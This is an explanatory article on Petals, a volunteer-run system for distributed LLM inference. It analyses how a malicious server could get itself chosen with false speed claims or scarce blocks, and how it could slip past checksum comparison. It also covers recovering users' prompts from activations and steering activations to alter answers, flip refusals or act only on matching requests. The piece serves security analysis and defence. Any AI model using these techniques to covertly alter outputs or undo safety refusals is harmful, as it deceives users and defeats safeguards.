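# Malicious servers in Petals: wrong and altered outputs in volunteer-run inference and fine-tuning

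## How Petals runs a model on volunteers' computers

Petals runs large language models on computers that volunteers share over the internet. Each computer holds a few consecutive layers of a model and runs them for strangers. One of these computers can send back wrong numbers, and the user's own program will turn them into text as though they were right. A hardware fault or a bug could cause this, or a volunteer could do it on purpose, to avoid doing the computation or to change what somebody else reads.

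A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To pick each token, a computer runs the text so far through a long series of calculations using the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. By 2022 several groups had published models with more than 100 billion parameters for anyone to download, but few people owned hardware that could run them. Eight researchers, most of them at Yandex, HSE University and Hugging Face, built Petals to address this problem. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. A year later, the same eight people published *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), which works out in full how the system recovers from lost connections and tests the system on more models.

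In Petals, the user's program is called the *client* and a volunteer's computer is called a *server*. The clients and servers connected for one model form a *swarm*, which is public if anyone may join and private if not. A machine can be both client and server at once, but nobody has to run a server to use the swarm.

It is unclear whether a public Petals swarm still runs in 2026. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, version 1.0.0 came out on 30 December 2022 and the latest release, version 2.2.0, on 6 September 2023. In October 2026 the index's *awesome-llama* listing showed no changes to the code in the past year and about 290 downloads a month. The Petals package page still advertises a public swarm and links to a monitor of its servers, but that text dates from the 2023 release, so it does not show that anyone is serving a model today. Yandex Research's *Petals*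 article notes that a volunteer platform works only while enough volunteers' graphics processors are handling requests. Anyone can still set up a private swarm, since the code is open and the project publishes a guide.

### Why the work has to be split

The main example in the 2022 paper is BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience research workshop had just released. What keeps BLOOM off an ordinary computer is memory. A consumer graphics processor (GPU) of the time, the GeForce RTX 3070, had enough arithmetic power to run the whole model for one token in under a second, but only a small fraction of the parameters fits on the card. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes:

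176 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 352 GB

352 GB ÷ 8 GB per card = 44 computers

Petals compresses the parameters to 8 bits, which halves the total and brings the count down to 22. The compression has very little effect on quality. On three standard language benchmarks, Borzunov and colleagues found that BLOOM's average accuracy was 70.1% at 16 bits and 70.3% at 8 bits.

These counts come from simple division, which assumes the model can be split anywhere, but Petals servers hold whole layers. BLOOM has 70 layers, each taking roughly 4.9 GB at 16 bits, so an 8 GB card would hold only one and the model would need 70 computers. At 8 bits, three layers fit on a card and the model needs 24 computers. A user relying on small volunteer machines therefore depends on at least 24 strangers' computers for every word.

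A single computer can run such a model by *offloading*, which keeps the parameters in ordinary memory and copies them onto the GPU a few layers at a time. However, the computer has to copy the entire model again for each new token. For BLOOM at 8 bits, that means moving 176 GB over a link that carries 32 GB a second, which takes at least 5.5 seconds per token. Petals instead sends the intermediate results of the calculation between computers. Sending these few kilobytes across the internet can take less time than moving gigabytes of parameters inside one machine.

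In the real-world test, 14 servers ran BLOOM for one client. They were personal and university machines across Europe and North America, with connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s, and four were behind firewalls. The client got 0.83 tokens per second, while offloading was calculated to reach at most 0.18. The 0.83 figure is now out of date because it describes a 2022 model on the GPUs its testers had available. The public swarm also worked for people outside the project. In *Petals*, a short blog note from January 2023, Willison reported getting it to run from a free online notebook after downloading 8 GB of BLOOM's 352 GB.

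### One token's path through the swarm

Suppose a user types "A cat sat" and wants the model to continue. The client first looks for a set of servers that together hold every layer of the model, and puts them in order to form a *chain*. It prefers fast chains and keeps the same one for the whole session unless something breaks.

The client then does the first step itself, using a table called the input embeddings that has one list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. BLOOM's table has 250,880 lists of 14,336 numbers each, about 3.6 billion parameters or 2% of the model. This table is most of what the client has to store, which is why Willison's download was so much smaller than the full model. The client looks up the lists for "A", "cat" and "sat" and sends them to the first server in the chain.

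The first server runs its *blocks*. A block is one transformer layer, and nearly all of a modern language model is a stack of them. Each block has two main parts. The attention part lets a token's numbers take in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "sat" can reflect that a cat is doing the sitting. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's numbers separately. The block outputs a new list of 14,336 numbers per token, the same shape as its input, and the next block starts from there. These intermediate lists are called *activations*. A reader could not make sense of them by looking, because they are unlabeled decimals whose meaning depends on the blocks still to come.

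When the first server finishes its last block, its activations go to the second server, which runs the next few blocks, and so on down the chain. The activations for one BLOOM token take up 28 kilobytes at 16 bits, and Petals compresses them to half that size before sending them.

The last server sends its output back to the client, which does the final step itself. The client combines the activations for "sat" with the output embeddings to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses these to pick the next token. It can always pick the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it picks "on", it adds "on" to the text, looks up its embedding, and sends the embedding through the chain of servers to get the token after that.

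Each server helps compute every token of the answer. With 22 servers, a 200-token reply requires more than 4,000 separate computations on other people's computers. The client does only the first and last steps for each token.

All of this is a *forward pass*, the calculation of outputs from inputs. Training also needs a *backward pass*, which starts from the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was. It works back through the blocks to calculate the gradients, which are the rates at which the loss would change with each number. Petals servers run backward passes for users who fine-tune small add-ons to the model, but the servers' own parameters don't change.

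### Two stores of past work

When the client sends "on" through the chain in the second round, the attention part of each block also needs information about "A", "cat" and "sat". For every token, a block computes two further lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. If a server recomputed these each time, the amount of computation would grow steeply with the length of the text. The server therefore keeps them in an *attention cache* until the session ends, so the client has to send only the newest token.

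For a model the size of GPT-3, Borzunov and colleagues put the total size of these caches at 9.6 GB for a single text of 2,048 tokens. Each server holds the part for its own blocks, and that part is lost if the server goes offline.

For this reason, the client saves every input sent to each server, in order. These inputs are much smaller than the keys and values. For BLOOM, the inputs for 2,048 tokens take up about 59 MB per server at 16 bits. The client holds no blocks, so it can't rebuild a lost cache itself, but it can send the saved inputs to another server that has the right blocks and can rebuild it.

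In the first design, all activations passed through the client on their way from one server to the next. The client could save them with no extra effort, but the design was slow for users far from their servers. Version 2.0.0, released in July 2023, let servers send activations straight to each other, as the release notes on Ecosyste.ms show. Each server now sends its output both to the next server and to the client. According to the 2023 paper, the two recipients can compare checksums, short codes computed from the data, to make sure they received the same thing. This would catch a server that sent them different arrays, but not one that sent both the same wrong array.

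### When a server disconnects

Volunteers switch their computers off, and home connections drop. The 2023 paper gives the recovery procedure as pseudocode, and for text generation it goes like this:

1. A request to a server fails. The client closes the connection and takes from its store all the inputs it had sent to that server.
2. The client bans the server, which here means striking it off the client's own list of servers to use.
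3. It works out which blocks are now missing and finds the fastest server, or short sequence of servers, that holds them.
4. It sends the saved inputs to the replacement in one go. The replacement runs its blocks over them and so fills a new attention cache with the keys and values that the lost server had held.
5. The replacement takes the lost server's place in the chain, and the client carries on from the token where the failure happened.

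If the replacement server fails too, the client bans it and tries another. Recovering from a failure is simpler during fine-tuning, which needs no attention cache between requests. The client just repeats the request that failed.

Borzunov and colleagues tested the procedure on a smaller version of BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, divided among four GPUs. They made transfers between the stages fail at random and compared it with two other methods. One kept attention caches but started the whole text again after any failure. The other kept no caches and recomputed all earlier tokens at every step. Speeds are in tokens per second.

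| Method | 128 tokens, no failures | 128 tokens, 1% of transfers fail | 1,024 tokens, no failures | 1,024 tokens, 1% of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caches, restart after a failure | 17.1 | 0.18 | 15.5 | did not finish in an hour |
| No caches | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 11.4 | 3.38 | 10.7 | 2.17 |

Restarting is the fastest method when no transfers fail, but its speed drops sharply when some do. Generating 128 tokens over four stages takes about 500 transfers, so at a 1% failure rate around five of them fail, and an attempt with no failures is rare. Petals is somewhat slower than restarting when nothing fails, which the paper attributes to a less mature implementation, but it keeps working through failures. The team also shut down random servers during generation and fine-tuning on the full system to check that the outputs and gradients were still correct.

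### When a server answers wrongly

Every failure in these tests was a server that stopped responding, which is the only kind of failure the recovery procedure handles. The procedure starts when a request fails and does not check the values in successful replies. If a server responds promptly with wrong activations, the client keeps it in the chain, saves its output and passes it on.

Recovery from a disconnection can preserve earlier errors. If the third server in a chain returns wrong activations, the client stores them as the fourth server's inputs. If the fourth server then disconnects, the client sends those inputs to a replacement, which builds its new cache from them, so the text remains corrupt even though the replacement works correctly.

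The introduction to the 2023 paper promises "the same correctness guarantees as when running locally". In context, this promise is about a swarm of unreliable devices, and it holds when servers either compute correctly or drop out. It would be too strong for a public swarm, where servers might also return wrong results. Both papers discuss this possibility near the end, in almost the same words. They "assume that servers in our system are run by many independent parties", some of which may return incorrect outputs instead of the real results of forward and backward passes.

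According to the Petals paper, a server might return wrong outputs out of malicious intent "to influence other people's outputs" or to earn a reward "for serving layers without actually performing the calculations".

The second motive depends on a points scheme that the papers only propose. Because people can use the swarm without contributing to it, servers would earn points that their owners could spend on faster service or exchange for something else. A server that sends back random numbers would cost almost nothing to run and earn as many points as an honest one, unless somebody checked its outputs. The released software offers only a small reward, which is hardly a strong reason to cheat. Volunteers who host ten or more blocks can have their name or a link shown on the swarm monitor. The first motive doesn't depend on points, so it applies to any public swarm from the day it opens.

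In an early README, the Petals developers warned that servers in the public swarm could recover users' inputs and outputs "or modify them in a malicious way". For this reason, they asked people to keep sensitive data off the public swarm and advised them to set up a private one among trusted people and organisations. On the current package page, they warn users only about privacy. The page's one security note assures volunteers that hosting a server does not let other people run their own code on it, but this does not protect a user whose chain includes a malicious server.

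## How clients choose servers and how a malicious one gets chosen

A malicious server can only harm users whose clients put it in their chains. In Petals, each server picks the blocks it will hold and each client picks the servers it will use, without a central operator to match them. Both rely on a shared directory that the servers fill in themselves.

### How a server joins

The directory is a *distributed hash table*, a lookup table with no central machine. The participants each store some of its entries and can look up the rest. For every block of the model, it lists the servers that hold the block and the speed each of them has announced. Borzunov and colleagues describe how a new server uses it:

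1. The server measures its own speed. It tests its internet connection through a public web service, runs a short benchmark on its GPU, and expresses both results in tokens per second. The lower figure is its *throughput*, which it saves for future runs.
2. It reads the directory and adds up, for each block, the throughput of all the servers that hold that block or are loading it.
3. It picks the stretch of consecutive blocks where these totals are lowest. Normally it takes as many blocks as fit in its GPU memory.
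4. It announces its blocks and its throughput in the directory, and repeats the announcement at regular intervals.

To write the rule in step 3 in symbols, let t(i) be the total throughput of block i, and let K be the number of blocks the server can hold. The server starts at

start = the i that minimises sorted[ t(i), t(i+1), …, t(i+K−1) ]

For each possible starting block, the server sorts the K totals from lowest to highest. It then compares these lists by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. If two lists are identical, the earlier starting block takes precedence.

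Suppose a model has six blocks with totals of 300, 200, 100, 250, 100 and 400 tokens per second, and the new server can hold two consecutive blocks. Four of the five possible pairs include a block with a total of 100. Of these, the server takes blocks 2 and 3, because the other block in that pair has the lowest total, 200. The rule compares the lowest totals first because the slowest block limits the whole swarm.

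Servers periodically check whether they should switch to different blocks. A server switches only if it calculates that doing so would raise the swarm's throughput by at least 20%, because every switch wipes the attention caches for the blocks involved.

All of this runs on the volunteer's own computer. In an early version of the server code, the file *block selection* adds up the announced throughputs exactly as they appear in the directory. Even a figure reported honestly can be partly a guess, because a server whose connection test fails uses an assumed speed of 100 Mbit/s, according to Petals' *Releases* page.

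### How a client builds its chain

To generate text, the client looks for the chain that will take the least time per token. This is a shortest-path problem, like finding the fastest route on a road map. Each server is a road from its first block to its last, and the length of the road is the time the client expects the server to take:

time for one server = network latency + number of blocks × computing time per block

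The client measures latency by *pinging* candidate servers, which means sending a short message and timing the reply. It calculates computing time from the speed each server announced, without measuring it. The search runs in the background for as long as the client does, so the client can adjust its route quickly when a server leaves.

The released software relies on servers' own reports more than this description suggests. Version 2.0.0 introduced shortest-path routing and direct transfers between servers, so latency between servers began to matter. Petals' *Commit Graph*, the log of changes to the client's code, shows that the client pings only the servers that could come first or last in the chain. For the others it uses the directory, where each server publishes its ping times to the servers that could come after it. The client also uses the directory to avoid servers that seem short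 of memory for its attention cache.

Clients choose servers differently for fine-tuning, where they process many texts at once and total throughput matters more than latency. From version 1.1.5, the client picked servers at random, with chances proportional to their announced throughput. In the developers' example, three servers hold the same blocks and have throughputs of 1,000, 500 and 1. The slowest gets less than 0.1% of the requests, compared with a third under an even draw. A later change favours servers that hold more blocks, to shorten the chain, but keeps some randomness to spread the load.

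### What this offers an attacker

Neither Petals paper tests an attack on routing. The possibilities below are inferences from the way the protocol works.

The simplest way for a malicious server to get chosen is to announce a false speed. Suppose two servers hold the same ten blocks. The honest one has a latency of 40 ms and needs 3 ms per block, for a total of 70 ms. The malicious one also needs 3 ms per block but has a latency of 60 ms, so its true total is 90 ms. If it announces 0.5 ms per block, the client calculates a total of 65 ms and chooses it. If the client measures the latency itself, no announced speed can bring that total below 60 ms. A server in the middle of a chain could also publish false ping times to the servers after it.

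The routing procedure would probably not detect a server that overstates its speed. The client drops a server when a request fails, not when the server is slower than announced. A slow server would have to miss the time limit for a request to be dropped, and the developers raised the default limit because 30 seconds was too short for many uses. A server that makes up its outputs is even less likely to be detected, because it skips the computation and may be as fast as it claims.

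Announcing a false speed works even better when clients weight their choice of fine-tuning servers by throughput. In the developers' example, if the server with a throughput of 1 announced 10,000, its share of requests would rise to 87%.

A false speed would also affect which blocks honest servers choose to hold. If a malicious server announces a very high throughput for blocks 2 and 3, those blocks look well supplied, so new servers choose others. Honest servers that already hold blocks 2 and 3 may also move if another part of the model seems less well supplied. The attacker would then have fewer competitors for the blocks it holds.

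Some home computers are reachable only through a *relay*, a third machine that forwards their traffic. Petals servers in this position announce a lower throughput to account for the poor connection. KwaaiNet, a newer network whose software uses a Petals-style formula, multiplies the network speed of such a server by 0.2 and stores its measured computing speed in a file on the operator's disk. An operator could edit the file or change the code to announce a higher throughput.

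An attacker targeting a particular person could also place a server near them, for example by renting a machine in the same city. The client would correctly measure a low latency. Latency makes a large difference in long chains. When Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 12 simulated servers, raising the round-trip time from under 5 ms to 100 ms cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second. A nearby server can therefore be a better choice than a faster one on another continent. Placing a server nearby would work best at the two ends of the chain, where the client pings servers itself.

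The surest way for a malicious server to get into a client's chain is to hold blocks that few other servers hold. If it is the only server with block 40, every client has to use it, however slow or distant it is. An attacker could get such blocks by following the selection rule, which assigns each new server to the blocks with the least throughput.

Blocks could become scarce at quiet times of day. To test load balancing, the Petals team simulated 206 servers that switched on and off in a daily cycle, each holding between one and ten of BLOOM's 70 blocks. At the low points, only 15 to 25 servers were active. At an average of 5.5 blocks each, that is 1.2 to 2 servers per block, compared with about eight at the busiest times. These numbers come from the simulation's design, not a real swarm, but at such low levels it could take only a few departures to leave a single server holding a block.

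A client may go back to such a server after banning it, because the Petals developers changed the client to ignore its list of failed servers when every server holding a given block is on the list. They wanted users to see the actual error instead of a message that no servers were available. A failed request would therefore not shut out an attacker with a scarce block.

### How likely a chain is to include a malicious server

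A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a fraction f of the servers is malicious and the client picks each of the k servers in its chain at random. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − f, so all k are honest with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability that the chain includes at least one malicious server is

1 − (1 − f)^k

The table shows this exposure for chains of 3, 14 and 22 servers. BLOOM ran on 3 servers with large data-centre GPUs in the Petals team's tests and on 14 servers in the real-world test. The figure of 22 is a simple count for servers with 8 GB cards.

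| Share of servers that are malicious | 3 servers | 14 servers | 22 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 13% | 20% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% | 68% |
| 20% | 49% | 96% | 99% |

Long chains are risky even when most servers in the swarm are honest. The exposure of a 22-server chain stays below 10% only if fewer than one server in 200 is malicious. Because f is the share of servers that are malicious, not the share of people, one person can raise it by running many servers.

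A shorter chain lowers the exposure. Version 2.0.0 introduced 4-bit compression, which needs about 40% less GPU memory than 8-bit compression. That would cut the chain from 22 servers to about 13 and the exposure at f = 5% from 68% to 49%. If a user contributes one 8 GB card and it serves as one of the 22 servers, the exposure falls only to 66%.

Real clients prefer servers that are close and claim to be fast, so an attacker who exploits these preferences gets into more chains than it would if clients chose at random. It gets into fewer if the honest servers are better placed. The malicious share can also differ from block to block. If only malicious servers hold a particular block, every chain includes at least one of them, even if they are a tiny part of the swarm.

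Routing also affects how the risk builds up over time. If a client chose three new servers at random for each of ten sessions, with f = 5%, it would have a 79% chance of using a malicious server at least once. A client that looks for the fastest chain will tend to find the same one each time, as long as the swarm stays the same. Most users would then never use the malicious server, while those near it would use it in every session. Disconnections increase exposure because each replacement server could be malicious.

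### What users can do

The project's advice to users is about privacy, apart from the early README's warning that servers might read or modify data. Petals (2023), the README from August of that year, suggests a private swarm for sensitive data, and the two papers add the option of using only trusted servers. These measures also reduce the risk of altered outputs.

Since version 1.1.3, the client has had an `allowed_servers` option that restricts it to servers the user lists. The release notes suggest it for people who want only servers they trust to process their data. This would keep an unknown malicious server out of the chain, whatever speed it announced. But the user has to know who runs each listed server, and together those servers must hold every block. If one goes offline and no other listed server has its blocks, generation stops. The privacy risk discussed in the papers comes mainly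 from the servers that hold the first blocks, which can recover the user's text from their inputs. A server at any position can return a wrong result, so protecting against altered text requires trusting every server in the chain.

Version 2.1.0 added the opposite option, `blocked_servers`. The user copies the identifiers of unwanted servers from the public swarm monitor, and the client avoids them. This helps only against servers the user already suspects, and the recovery procedure doesn't indicate which server in a chain returned wrong numbers. A blocked operator could also rejoin under a new identity.

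Members of a private swarm keep strangers out by starting their own network with the `--new_swarm` option and not connecting to the public one. They must supply enough GPU memory for the entire model, which for BLOOM at 8 bits means at least 24 computers with 8 GB cards, or a few much larger machines. A member's server can still return wrong results because of a hardware fault, a bug or a break-in, and the client would accept them. An allow list has the same weakness because it also restricts who can send results but does not check the results.

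### Choosing by more than speed

*Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge* (2026) presents G-TRAC, a newer design that also looks for the shortest path through a chain of peers but limits the search by how reliable each peer has been in practice. This would help with servers that often disconnect, but if reliability means completing requests, a server that promptly returns wrong numbers would still score well.

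*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes the Open Inference Market, which tests volunteers' machines before assigning them jobs. Each machine first submits a signed quote that states its hardware, the models it can run and its price. An intermediary called the *gateway* tests these claims with questions whose answers it already knows, and checks that the machine can recover from a disconnection. The gateway then assigns jobs according to price, deadline, whether the machine has the model loaded, and how much risk the customer accepts. The market begins with models that fit on a single consumer GPU, so a job depends on one machine and the exposure at f = 5% is 5%, not 68%. Passing the test shows only that a machine can do the work, so the design adds random checks afterwards and holds back recent earnings, which a cheater would lose. Users have to trust the gateway's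 operator, a role that Petals does not have. An early version called BeeNet is running and answered all 32 of Lin and Zhang's trial requests, but every reply carried the same hardware label, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the system screens independent volunteers.

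## What a malicious server can do to generated text

Once a server is in a client's chain, its operator can send back random numbers, results from a stripped-down model, or results altered slightly to change the model's answer, and the client will accept any of them. Random numbers and stripped-down models mostly make the text worse. A targeted alteration can do more harm because the text still reads well and the user has no reason to doubt it.

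### Wrong outputs without a target

Sending random numbers takes the least work, since the server needs no GPU and doesn't even have to download its blocks. Later servers then receive no information about the prompt, so the user probably gets gibberish. A person reading the output would notice at once, but the problem could go undetected in a script that uses the swarm to sort thousands of product reviews into good and bad, because the script could still end up with a label for every review.

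A lazy operator could do better by skipping blocks. Every transformer block has a *residual connection*, which adds what the block calculates to what it received:

output = input + change calculated by the block

A server can skip its blocks and send its input on unchanged, which saves nearly as much work as sending random numbers. The activations then lack the changes those blocks would have made, but later blocks can still use them. A server with three of BLOOM's 70 blocks would leave out about 4% of the model this way. Neither Petals paper measures the effect on the text, but a fluent, somewhat worse answer seems more likely than gibberish.

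Lower precision would be even harder to notice. Petals' own 8-bit compression hardly affects quality, and a server that compressed its blocks further would probably make the answers only a little worse. This would save the operator memory but might not increase speed. On the same GPUs, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM at 3.95 tokens per second in 8-bit precision and 4.18 in 16-bit. But if a swarm awarded points for each block served, the operator could use the saved memory to earn more points, because a server that halves the size of its blocks can hold twice as many.

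An operator could also run a different model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers companies that run models for customers, lists this among the ways a provider could cheat, along with sending stored answers to similar questions. A Petals server has fewer models to choose from than a company that runs the whole model, because its output has to fit the next server's blocks. The 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM uses 4,096 numbers per token and the large version uses 14,336, so the smaller model's blocks can't replace the larger one's. The blocks of BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of the large model, do fit. A volunteer could load them into a BLOOM swarm by mistake, or use one copy to serve two swarms. The user would get readable text from a mixture of two models.

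*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking decentralised inference, mentions another shortcut: reusing old results. If a Petals server sent its output for the previous token again, the later blocks would get no information about the newest token, and the text might repeat itself or drift. *DeServe* (2025), a system for running models on contributors' machines, warns that a contributor could claim to have a GPU but use a cheap processor instead. In Petals, that alone would delay the results without making them wrong.

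### How one wrong reply spreads

Suppose a chain has four servers and the client has sent "A cat sat" one token at a time. The second server returns wrong activations for "sat" but computes everything else correctly. The third server runs its blocks correctly on the bad input, so each block computes a wrong key and value for "sat" and stores them in the server's attention cache. The third server's output for "sat" is also wrong, so the fourth server stores wrong keys and values for "sat" too. The client then turns the fourth server's output into probabilities for the next token.

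Whether the next word changes depends on how close the choice was. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

probability of "on" ÷ probability of "down" = e^(score of "on" − score of "down")

Suppose the correct probabilities are 50% for "on" and 25% for "down", a score difference of 0.69. An error that raises the score of "down" by 0.5 relative to "on" reduces the ratio of their probabilities from 2 to about 1.2. A client that always picks the most likely token would still write "on", but a client that draws at random would write "down" more often than it should. An error of 1 reduces the ratio to 0.74, making "down" more likely than "on".

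Now suppose the client picked "on" anyway, and the second server kept its own cache correct and has gone back to computing correctly. The third server then gets a correct input for "on", and its first block calculates a correct key and value from it. But that block's attention also uses the incorrect entries stored for "sat", so its result is wrong. The remaining blocks work from that result, so the keys and values they store for "on" are wrong too. The table shows where the errors are.

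| Stored data | Entries for "sat" | Entries for "on" |
|---|---|---|
| First server's cache | correct | correct |
| Client's saved inputs for the second server | correct | correct |
| Client's saved inputs for the third server | wrong | correct |
| Third server's cache | wrong in every block | correct in the first block, wrong in the rest |
| Client's saved inputs for the fourth server | wrong | wrong |
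| Fourth server's cache | wrong in every block | wrong in every block |

These later errors may be small, because attention gives every earlier token a weight and the weights add up to 1. If "on" gives "sat" a weight of 0.02, only a fiftieth of the error in the value for "sat" reaches "on", although a wrong key can change the weight itself. One bad token in a long text may have little effect unless later tokens give it a large weight. A wrong reply in the first round of a normal session could do more damage, because the client sends the whole prompt in that round. That single reply can corrupt the later servers' entries for every word of the prompt, and every generated token draws on those entries.

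Errors also spread through the generated text. If the client picks "down", it sends that word through the whole chain, and every server, including the first, stores keys and values for a word the model would not have chosen. Those entries are correct for the text as it now stands, but the reply would continue the wrong sentence even if every server computed perfectly from then on.

### Why replacing the server is not enough

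If the client finds out that the second server was at fault, it could ban that server and run the recovery procedure as if the server had disconnected. The client's saved inputs for the second server came from the first server and are correct, so the replacement would build a correct cache from them. But the third and fourth servers would keep their corrupted caches. Replacing those two servers wouldn't help, because their replacements would rebuild the caches from saved inputs that also contain errors.

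One step in the 2023 paper's pseudocode comes close to solving this. When the replacement runs its blocks over the saved inputs, it produces correct outputs for all the past tokens. The procedure uses these outputs only when the missing blocks are split among several servers and one must pass its outputs to the next. It doesn't use the last replacement's outputs, because after an ordinary disconnection the later servers have already processed the same activations. After a wrong reply, however, the later servers need those outputs.

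A full repair would have to redo the calculation from the first bad stage onwards:

1. The replacement runs its blocks over all the saved inputs, which gives correct activations for every token so far.
2. Each later server discards its cache and builds a new one from the corrected activations, and the client replaces its saved inputs for those servers.
3. The client calculates new scores at every position and looks for the first word that it would now choose differently.
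4. It cuts the text at that word and generates the rest again. All the servers, including those before the faulty one, have to drop their cache entries for the deleted words.

The third step is simple for a client that always picks the most likely token. A client that samples tokens at random would need the random numbers it used the first time. Without them, it is safest to delete everything after the first wrong reply.

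The earlier a wrong result changes the text, the more the client has to regenerate. If the eighth of 22 servers sends a wrong result that changes the 121st token of a 200-token reply, the client must generate 80 tokens again. That takes 80 × 22 = 1,760 computations on other people's machines, or 40% of the work for the whole reply, in addition to rebuilding the caches. By comparison, replacing a disconnected server takes one pass through the missing blocks. If the client doesn't know when the wrong results began, it has to recheck the text from the prompt.

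### What the checksum comparison catches

Each server sends its output to both the next server and the client, so a malicious one could send them different arrays. If only the next server received a wrong array, the text would change but the client's saved inputs would still be correct, so examining them later would not reveal the change. If the malicious server sent the wrong array only to the client, the text would be unaffected until the next server disconnected and the client loaded the wrong values into its replacement.

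The checksum comparison that Borzunov and colleagues describe handles both cases, but it doesn't catch a server that sends the same wrong array to both recipients.

The paper proposes comparing the codes in the background so that generation doesn't have to wait, so the next server may store wrong keys and values before anyone sees a mismatch. The comparison also relies on the next server to report its code truthfully. An operator who runs two neighbouring servers could make the second report whatever code the client expects, and a malicious server could report a false code to cast suspicion on an honest server before it. The last server in the chain sends its output only to the client, so there is no second copy to compare.

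Digital signatures would help show who sent what. In *VeriLLM*, each machine signs the activations it passes on, so nobody can alter them on the way without forging a signature. A signature doesn't show that the activations were computed correctly, so *VeriLLM* checks them by recomputation.

### What an attacker can learn about a request

To change a reply in a particular way, an operator needs some idea of what the user asked. The models in Petals are public, so the operator can download all the weights and study the model offline. During a session, the server also receives the activations for every token it processes. It doesn't receive the other servers' caches or the client's random draws, and most servers never receive the text in readable form.

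The first server's operator can read the text. The client sends that server entries from the public table of input embeddings, and the operator can look up which token each one belongs to. The client also sends the embedding of each new token it picks, so the operator can read the reply as it is generated.

Recovering the prompt is harder further down the chain, where the blocks have already mixed information from different tokens. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could still recover. They split Llama-65B evenly among four participants, one of which was the attacker. The attacker did its own computation correctly but recorded the activations it received and later tried to reconstruct the prompt from them.

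In the hardest case, the attacker was the last of the four participants and received activations that had already gone through three quarters of the model. It recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. In one example, nearly all the errors were in the opening words, where the flight number JP650 came out as "pp250", and the rest of the review was recovered almost word for word. Adding random noise to the activations lowered the accuracy only to 79.5%. In a separate test, the attacker recovered 85.4% without knowing the fine-tuned add-ons the other participants were using.

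Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, give a reason why so much of the prompt survives in the activations. They ran two sentences that differed only in the word "dog" or "cat" through the first layer of two models. The activations differed far more at that word than at any later one, so each token's activations mostly reflect the token itself. Their attacks recovered over 90% of the text in two settings, and usually more than half when the attacker had few queries and no sample data. They recovered more from early layers than from later ones. Luo and colleagues used smaller models and assumed the attacker knew only its own part of the model, while Qu and colleagues assumed the attacker knew all the weights. Qu and colleagues' assumption fits a public Petals swarm better, so placing a malicious server late in the chain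 is weak protection for the prompt.

Both studies are about privacy, and their attackers return correct results. An attacker who wants to change a reply has less time, because the server has to answer before the request times out. But the attacker may not need the full prompt. Recognising that the user is asking about medicine or writing in German could be enough. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* that activations alone can reveal sensitive personal attributes, which suggests that an operator could also single out a type of user.

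Defences against prompt recovery would make this kind of targeting harder. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained representations to carry less information about the prompt, which reduced the success of attacks by up to 35%. A server could still return wrong results without reading the prompt.

### How a change in activations changes the answer

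BLOOM's 14,336 activations for a token can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable properties of the text or of the model's behaviour. *Activation steering* moves the activations along one of these directions to change what the later blocks compute. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), a survey of attacks, notes that steering can reliably guide a model's output and needs much less computation than retraining.

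Refusals are the best-studied case. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training often leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) represents the difference between complying and refusing as a single direction in the model's activations. Shifting the activations one way along this direction can make a model answer something it would normally refuse, which Wang and Shu (2023) set out to do with safety-trained models in *Backdoor Activation Attack*. In principle, shifting them the other way could make the model refuse a harmless question.

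The same reasoning applies to facts and topics. To continue "The capital of France is", the model has to bring information about France into the activations for the last word. If a server changed those activations to resemble the ones for Italy, the later blocks could run correctly and still produce "Rome". A server could change the topic of the text in a similar way, but the shift would affect many tokens instead of one.

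The effect is easiest to calculate after the last block. Leaving out a rescaling step, the client scores each token *w* by multiplying the final activations *h* with that token's output embedding *u*, number by number, and adding up the results:

score(w) = u(w) · h

If a server adds a change *d* to the activations, the score of w shifts by u(w) · d. A change that points in the same direction as the embedding of "Rome" raises the score of "Rome" as much as a change of that size can. A random change has very little effect, because in a space with 14,336 dimensions, only about 1/120 of its length (1/√14,336) typically lies along any one direction.

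Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spots of Detection* that small, deliberately chosen changes by one participant cut models' average success on tasks to about 3%, while random changes of the same size left it almost unchanged. An error's size is therefore a poor measure of the harm it can do, which matters when a check has to tell a wrong output from a rounding difference.

### Changing only some replies

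A server runs whatever program its operator installs, and that program can check incoming activations before processing them. It could return correct results for almost all requests and alter the result only when a request matches a pattern, such as a company's name or a question about an election. If one request in a thousand matched, the other 999 would get correct replies, and users who sent only those requests could use the server for months and recommend it in good faith.

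Su, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this type on collaborative inference in *ActivationBackdoor* (2026). According to Shi and colleagues, the attack uses conditional activation steering, in which a participant changes the activations while the model is running, but only when a condition holds. Su's team tested whether BadActs, a defence that looks for statistically unusual activations, could detect the changes. They did not focus on checks that verify the computation itself, and their method did not explicitly minimise the changes. The attack therefore shows that conditional changes are feasible in a split model, but it is weaker evidence that they would go undetected when compared with a correct result.

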